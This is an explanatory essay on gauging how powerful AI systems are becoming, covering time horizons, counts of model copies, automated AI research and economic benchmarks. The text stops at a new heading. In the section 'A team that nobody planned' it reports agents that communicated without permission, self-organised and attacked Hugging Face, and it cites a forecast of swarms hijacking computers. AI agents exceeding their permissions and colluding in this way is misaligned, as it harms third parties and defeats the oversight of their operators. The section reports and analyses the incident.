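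The strongest claim of this kind comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares data on how AI performs at work inside OpenAI and Google with 80% horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart and general capability scores. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap arises because the extrapolations go far beyond what METR considers reliable. Some may also come from the comparison with staff who know their projects well, which made a difference of up to 18 times in METR's experiment. But OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

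METR's main reply is that, in the 2025 data, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth there, although the horizons were very different. If models improve at the same rate on messy work, they would reach the same horizons there, but later. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months each.

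Naam disputes this. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one, so the gap between the two is widening. If he is right, progress on clean tasks is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a whole job. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle the matter, but they provide a more direct test than a comparison between two groups of benchmark tasks.

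AI may continue to improve more slowly at messy work, plausibly because developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy when software can recognise success and hard when success is vague or takes months to appear. METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

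The objection is weaker for some dangers than for others. Success at hacking is easy to check, so METR's clean tasks are a reasonable guide to how much hacking a system can do alone. Winning over officials or keeping a front company going for a year is much messier work, and a system's time horizon on software tasks could greatly overstate its chances of success.

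## Many copies at high speed

A time horizon describes one copy of a system, but a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow, each starting with all of the model's skills. If a model is as skilled as a good virologist, its copies could do the work of a whole institute of virologists. This is why people who argue about risk count copies, and why Bostrom could treat sheer numbers as one form of superintelligence.

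Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that a developer can double a model's output by running twice as many copies, with no further training. If the developer also uses twice the training computation to produce a better model, output can quadruple, because there are more copies and each is more efficient.

Amodei expects computing clusters to be large enough by about 2027 to run the millions of copies he describes, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expected a higher number, perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" once AGI exists.

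### The calculation

The estimate is a division:

copies = usable computing power / computing power that one copy needs

Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. The computing power one copy needs is therefore the number of operations per token multiplied by the number of tokens per second.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* provides figures for late 2025. OpenAI's chips for running models were then equivalent to about 480,000 of NVIDIA's H100s. Epoch AI estimated that they could do around 10²⁵ useful operations a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, and that GPT-5 needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. It put human thinking at 380 words a minute, which is about 8.3 tokens a second. Dividing these figures gives the following numbers of copies running at once:

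| Operations per token | 35 tokens a second (4 times human thinking speed) | 83 tokens a second (10 times) | 830 tokens a second (100 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 33 million | 14 million | 1.4 million |
| 300 billion | 11 million | 4.6 million | 460,000 |
| 600 billion | 5.5 million | 2.3 million | 230,000 |

So OpenAI already had the hardware to run millions of copies of GPT-5 at ten times human thinking speed. At 100 times human speed, it could have run a million copies only if GPT-5 was near the small end of the range. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory at every step. Copies served together share each read, so running a few very fast copies uses the hardware less efficiently.

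A model that produces tokens ten times as fast as a person thinks does not necessarily work ten times as fast. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At 83 tokens a second, generating them takes from 20 minutes to more than three hours. METR observed that agents usually finish several times faster than people, which fits the shorter end of this range.

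The number of "workers" depends just as heavily on the conversion method. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. That equals the output of 80 million people if each person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Counting the people needed to do the tasks that GPT-5 does with those tokens gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the same computing power by a rough guess at what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000.

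### The chips of 2026

Measurements on newer chips avoid some of this guesswork. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and adds more agents until the responses become too slow. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once, each at 30 tokens a second, using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its older H200 ran 1.4 agents at once. Some of that gap may come from tuning, because NVIDIA configured the GB300 and Artificial Analysis configured the H200.

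At 57.5 agents per chip, a million copies need about 17,400 GB300 chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that 1.5 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. The total would be about 1.9 billion if every agent ran DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most capable models need far more hardware per copy, and if the chips ran those instead, the agents would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 people on a 40-hour week, so this is equivalent to roughly 33 to 170 million copies.

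These figures imply one to five copies of a top model per GB300 chip, so a million copies would need between 200,000 and a million chips. By NVIDIA's figures, a million GB300s draw a little under one gigawatt, not counting other processors, networking and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that OpenAI had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A leading company could therefore realistically run a million copies of a top model, though at one copy per chip they would take up much of its capacity.

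Running agents faster reduces the number that can run at once roughly in proportion, at least at moderate speeds. The trade news site Forkast gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens a second each, while NVIDIA gives 61,400 at 30. Both come to about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt, although the two figures may come from different versions of the benchmark.

The number of copies depends even more on how much text each one has to process. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens a second the world's NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips could produce at the end of 2025 with a model like the Chinese Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion for requests of 8,000 tokens and 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 570 million copies in the first case and 14 million in the second. An agent several days into a project, with a long history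 to consult, is closer to the second case.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Newer chips have improved in these respects too, so the capacity to run agents grew faster than computing power. Legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training would not measure this growth.

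Falling costs also allow more copies to run. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. A fixed budget therefore buys many more copies with last year's level of ability than it did a year earlier, but not necessarily more copies of the best current model.

Copies that do a company's own work compete with paying customers for this capacity, so not all of it is available for one purpose. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. A company or government that wanted a million copies for itself might have to turn customers away, which it could do in an emergency or if the expected gain were large enough.

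Amodei's figure of "millions" of copies is therefore well supported. The speeds he gives are harder to support for the best models, since GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at about 30 to 60 tokens a second in the spring, or four to seven times human thinking speed. Faster service exists, but it means running fewer copies. The highest tier of the AgentPerf benchmark for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, requires 180 tokens a second.

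### Whether a million copies equal a million workers

A copy of a current model cannot yet do everything a human worker can. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards for human work. Running more copies helps with tasks a model can do, but not with tasks it cannot do at all.

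Even a million perfect workers could not finish every project a million times faster. Suppose a drug project takes 100 weeks: 80 of analysis that a team can divide up, 10 of analysis in which each step depends on the last, and 10 of waiting for cells to grow. A million copies working at human speed would finish the first part almost at once, so the project would take about 20 weeks. If they also worked at ten times human speed, it would take about 11. It would still take at least 10 weeks however many copies there were and however fast they worked. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computing, which says that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

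The example also shows why Amodei needs both the number of copies and their speed. More copies shorten work that can be divided, while faster copies also shorten work that has to be done in order. Neither shortens the wait for the cells, and Amodei acknowledges that the response time of the physical world, or of software, may limit his systems.

Software delays matter more as models get faster. The AgentPerf benchmark assumes that an agent typically waits about one second each time it uses a tool. Including that wait, an agent that writes 300 tokens between tool calls takes about 9.6 seconds per step at 35 tokens a second and about 1.4 seconds at 830 tokens a second. Making the model about 24 times faster therefore makes the agent only about seven times faster.

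Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and more copies would not have helped with those unless they had different tools or information. The same problem arises when copies check one another's work. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the judgements of *n* copies is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten. Amodei suggests fine-tuning groups of copies for particular tasks, which should make their errors less alike, though they would still share most of their training. Shared errors matter less where success is easy to recognise, because one lucky copy is enough.

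Large teams are also hard to coordinate. A team of 1,000 has about 500,000 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a team of a million has about 500 billion. People handle this with hierarchies, in which most members talk only to a few others and some information gets lost. AI copies have an advantage because they can exchange notes quickly and, as Epoch AI points out, might share what they learn on the job. But each message a copy reads adds to the text it has to keep in context, and the Kimi calculation shows how much that can reduce the number of copies.

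These limits affect some dangers much more than others. Searching thousands of programs for flaws and reading a population's messages for a dictator both divide easily into separate jobs, so a million copies may do nearly as much as a million workers. Developing a new weapon involves more steps in sequence and more waiting for experiments.

### A team that nobody planned

The clearest evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate comes from an unplanned incident in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission during a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but they organised themselves into a hierarchy with assigned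 jobs, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

This is good evidence that agents can cooperate in large numbers without a human organiser. It is weaker evidence about a million copies, which would be about 800 times as many, and about work in which the agents do not all face the same test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries more about the agents' ability than about their number. He thinks a swarm with similar motives but greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage, though the July attack did minimal economic damage. He also forecasts that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

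### Copies in many hands

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable chips can run copies and no company can switch them off. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months. For cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each.

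AI chips are more concentrated than model weights. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so few organisations could run millions of copies of a model. Running thousands is much easier. At NVIDIA's measured rate, 21 GB300 chips could run 1,200 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same number that communicated in July, and one rack of 72 chips could run about 4,100.

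## Automating AI research as the threshold

A company with millions of copies of a model can use them to help build the next one. If the next model is better at this, it can speed up work on the one after that. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement. Some authors treat it as the most important threshold, because a system without Amodei's other properties could soon have successors that have them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

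Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, describe other dangers that could follow. AI might get better at helping people engineer viruses before anyone has built defences, and models might improve faster than the tools for monitoring them. AI companies also appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so faster progress would widen the gap between their AI and everyone else's.

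Automating AI research would lead to dangerous systems only if it sped up progress a lot and that progress extended to the dangerous skills. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that training generally improves easily measured skills fastest, so faster AI research might produce systems that excel at hacking well before it produces systems that excel at political maneuvering.

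### How much of the work AI does

AI research is fully automated only when AI builds its successor without people. Much of the work can be automated before then. AI might write most of the code while people decide everything else. It might also run experiments towards goals that people set, or even choose the research directions while people check the results.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, defines five milestones. Two depend on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

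| Milestone | What the AI can do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All of an AI company's coding | Without human coders, the company would progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI research and development | Its research taste matches that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Research far beyond the best people | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
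| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all mental tasks, at least as well as top experts | Given three months and a large technology company's resources, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Virtually all mental tasks, far better than anyone | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

The first two tests also limit the AI to 5% of the company's computing power for coding and 1% for research taste. The tests for the two superintelligent levels are harder to run, because they measure the AI against an imaginary, unlimited population of people.

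AI can write nearly all of a company's code without being an Automated Coder, since engineers who write no code themselves may still decide what to build and catch mistakes. The AI Futures Project therefore also looks at how much AI speeds up coding. In its mid-2026 update, one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that AI was making coders about twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times.

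### Code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The article's introduction instead gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but 2024 is more plausible because output per engineer had already started to rise in 2025.

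Critics object that lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic agrees that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code went into tools and clean-up that nobody would otherwise have worked on. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

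The code figures may still imply a substantial gain. In an opinion piece for METR that some colleagues dispute, Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code means researchers get more than twice as much done. In one standard economic model, output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of other work, each raised to the power of its share of the job. If coding was half the job, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. If it was a third, output doubles, since 8^(1/3) is 2.

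This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. A discussion of Kwa's note covers the opposite extreme, in which research requires code and other work in fixed proportions. If other work took half of everyone's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. So either the proportions are flexible, or much of the eightfold increase is code that the research did not require.

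### Experiments

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure shouldn't be read as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

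METR ran a test with much less room for improvement. The Decoder reports that it had six AI models try to speed up a training program that people had already heavily optimised. The program came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a project whose 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, and the models started from its 78th record. The models could each spend up to $10,000 on computing but made only small further gains. People also found it hard, needing about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

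Claude has also run a research project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

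OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account. It announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, a figure that measures how long the agents ran rather than how much they achieved. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

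### Research directions

There is much less evidence on whether AI can decide what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

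Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so these percentages do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers go off course at one moment in ten, for example, Mythos Preview would beat them about 24% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that models are improving, although with 129 moments each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points.

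OpenAI found that very little of the text its coding agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about the agents' influence, since a decision that redirects a month of work can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Anthropic replies that choosing directions may matter less than critics think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Research taste may also be easier to automate than it seems. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

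### What the remaining work does to the total

Suppose it takes 100 days of work to develop a new model, and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the whole job takes 28 days:

100 / (20 + 80/10) = 100/28 ≈ 3.6

The work is therefore about 3.6 times faster rather than ten, again because of Amdahl's law. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the job would be only five times faster. Automating a larger share of the work helps more than speeding up the part already automated. If 95% of the work were done ten times faster, the whole job would be 6.9 times faster, and if all of it were, the job would be ten times faster.

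Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. It now has Claude review every change as well. Based on a retrospective test, that review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Better AI may not remove every bottleneck, because experiments also need chips. Pachocki writes that progress on algorithms tends to follow access to computing power, and he sees most new algorithms as discoveries made in the course of scaling up computers. If he is right, a million automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. The AI Futures Project replies that research taste gets more out of each experiment, and that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

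Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that full self-improvement is dangerous and may take time to achieve, and that companies should instead build AI that does research with people. In the calculation above, the time people spent on their share of the work would cap the speedup.

### Whether progress has sped up

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some outside support for this. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

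Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

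That effect is large but uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Fist and Khan also point out that Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August. That may have been too early to see a change that began in the summer, but METR's faster trend starts in October 2025, so the timing does not fully explain the difference.

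Companies also stand to gain from saying that AI is about to improve itself, because the claim can attract investors. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, published its June article as it prepared to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment for its assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

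Hype does not explain everything Anthropic has published, however. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From one indicator in the private version of that report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97, which a company that only wanted to impress investors would have rounded up.

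### Whether the loop would sustain itself

Research that goes twice as fast may not keep getting faster, because the easy ideas run out. The AI Futures Project asks how long the speedup from AI takes to double once people are no longer needed, assuming that research taste improves but the supply of chips does not grow. If each doubling takes less time than the last, progress accelerates more and more quickly until it reaches some other limit, but if each takes longer, the acceleration slows.

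In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first took a year, the fifth would take about 25 months. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter instead. If each took 70% as long as the last, the fifth would take less than three months. The full model includes a growing supply of chips, which makes progress faster in both cases. Some of its inputs come from data and the rest are guesses, so the 38% mainly reflects the modelers' view that both outcomes are plausible.

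### A waiting period for new models

Amodei proposes to slow recursive self-improvement by delaying the use of new models to improve future ones. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) calls for legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model this way. Anthropic will wait 14 days and may lengthen the delay over time. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successor without human intervention, but could in the near future.

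The delay may achieve less than it seems to. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August, when new security rules restricted where Astra could run. In one part of its research, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

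Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei makes the more modest claim that even a short wait prevents a newly finished model from starting work on its successor that same day.

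Anthropic's rule covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so somebody has to decide which research qualifies. Pachocki writes that progress in AI safety has usually been intertwined with progress in capabilities. His example is training models on human feedback, a safety technique that was also key to the first AI assistants.

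## Effect on the world as the test

Faster research inside an AI company matters to other people only once something changes outside the company. Several definitions of powerful AI are therefore based on results, such as economic growth, finished work or lost jobs, and don't specify which abilities produce them.

### Transformative AI and PASTA

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three ways AI could qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition. It could do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs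 or more than half of the world's wages. Or AI-based surveillance, weapons or other technology could drive the transition directly. A system could qualify in this third way while lacking many human abilities.

Other authors use "transformative AI" for smaller changes. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone therefore distinguish three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one field, such as warfare. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI causes change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and only this level matches Karnofsky's definition. Two people who both expect "transformative AI" may expect changes of very different sizes.

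In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky proposed a more specific idea called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is AI, whether one system or many, that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky argues that for most of history, more people came up with more ideas, which led to more resources, which supported more people. That loop weakened when richer societies stopped having more children. PASTA could restore it, because a richer world can build more chips and run more AI researchers on them.

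PASTA is harder to achieve than automating AI research because it also covers fields such as chemistry and medicine, where experiments take place in laboratories. It is defined by ability, although people usually discuss it alongside definitions by effect. Researchers could in principle test for PASTA before the economy had changed.

### What the Charter leaves open

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". 吴 divides this into three conditions: the systems cover a broad range of work, do it better than people and do it autonomously. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, but the Charter doesn't explain how to count "most".

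Suppose every job consists of ten equally valuable tasks, and AI outperforms people at nine of the ten in every job. It outperforms them at 90% of work if we count tasks, but at none if we count whole jobs. Now suppose instead that AI can do only the best-paid 30% of jobs, which earn 55% of all wages. It can then do most work as measured by wages, but not as measured by the number of jobs.

Experts seem to think the difference between tasks and jobs is large. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which the median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, while the forecast chance of full automation of labour did not reach 50% until 2116.

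OpenAI's Charter does not specify whether physical work counts. If it does, a system in a data centre would need good robots to outperform cleaners, nurses and builders. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers only computer work, perhaps because OpenAI has such work in mind, or because it is easier to test.

The date of the list matters too. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and machines now do most of that work better than people. Machines have therefore taken over most of the work that was valuable in 1800, but people moved into other jobs and the list changed. The same could happen with AI. Automated work tends to become cheap, so the work that only people can do makes up a growing share of wages. If the list keeps changing, AI might never be able to do "most" of the work on it. Karnofsky avoided this problem by tying his list to the jobs of 2016.

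The Charter's wording does not require AI to replace workers, because a system can outperform people without anyone using it in their place. Replacement would still be the most convincing evidence that a system outperforms people, since employers bear the consequences if it does the work badly.

Most occupations lack a good test of AI's abilities. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations and finds that they cover 924 of 18,797 tasks. Only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations have a task with at least five test questions. Mercor sells data and tests to AI developers, so it benefits if they think they need more. The paper also counts only public benchmarks that AI has not yet mastered, which leaves out some work that developers have tested.

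### Real freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from paid work that people had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each has a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold.

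An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. The most common failing was amateurish quality, followed by incomplete work such as videos that stopped early. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The latest scores from Scale Labs are 21.25% (51 projects) for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.83% (50 projects) for GPT-6 Astra.

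Better models explain only part of this rise, because the testers also improved the set-up. In 2025 each agent had a budget of $30 per project. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it. Scores still differed a lot between models under these conditions, with GPT-5.5 at 6.3% and Fable 5 at 15.8%. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 and GPT-5.5 had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

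GPT-5.5's 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index is also far below its 84.9% on GDPval. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, attributes the gap to the content and context of the benchmarks' tasks. The Remote Labor Index, for example, has many projects in design, video, audio and architecture. Whether GPT-5.5 outperformed people at "most" work therefore depends on which benchmark's tasks better represent work in the economy.

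Neither benchmark is a fair sample of paid work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, contact with clients and work whose results take months to appear. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and concludes that even high scores would not show that AI can do a whole profession.

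The index also gives a reason to be careful with time horizons. AI does worse on METR's software tasks the longer they take people, but it does about as well on the index's long projects as on its short ones. The Center for AI Safety notes that transcribing music is quick for a professional but still too hard for AI, while AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon of one working week on software tasks therefore can't be converted into a share of remote work that AI can do.

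Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. It put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human judges gave. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges do badly.

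### More code, slightly more software

A system can do a task well without adding much to what an organisation produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The AI tools they studied ranged from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people whose own AI use had gone undetected.

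| Measure of output | Level after adopting all the tools (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps grew on most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow on any of them.

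Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, the standard formula is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI's contribution, *H* is the human one and both start at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Making *A* infinite raises it by only 26%, because the human part still holds it back.

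For the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, this formula gives 1.26 times the output, while Kwa calculated 2.8 times for a job that is half coding. An AI company may be better than the average GitHub developer at removing bottlenecks, but the estimate depends heavily on whether extra code can substitute for other work.

The study probably misses some of the benefit. Demirer and colleagues could not measure software quality directly, and their data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to. These limitations are less able to explain why use of new apps stayed flat, although people may need more time to find the apps.

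### Jobs and hiring

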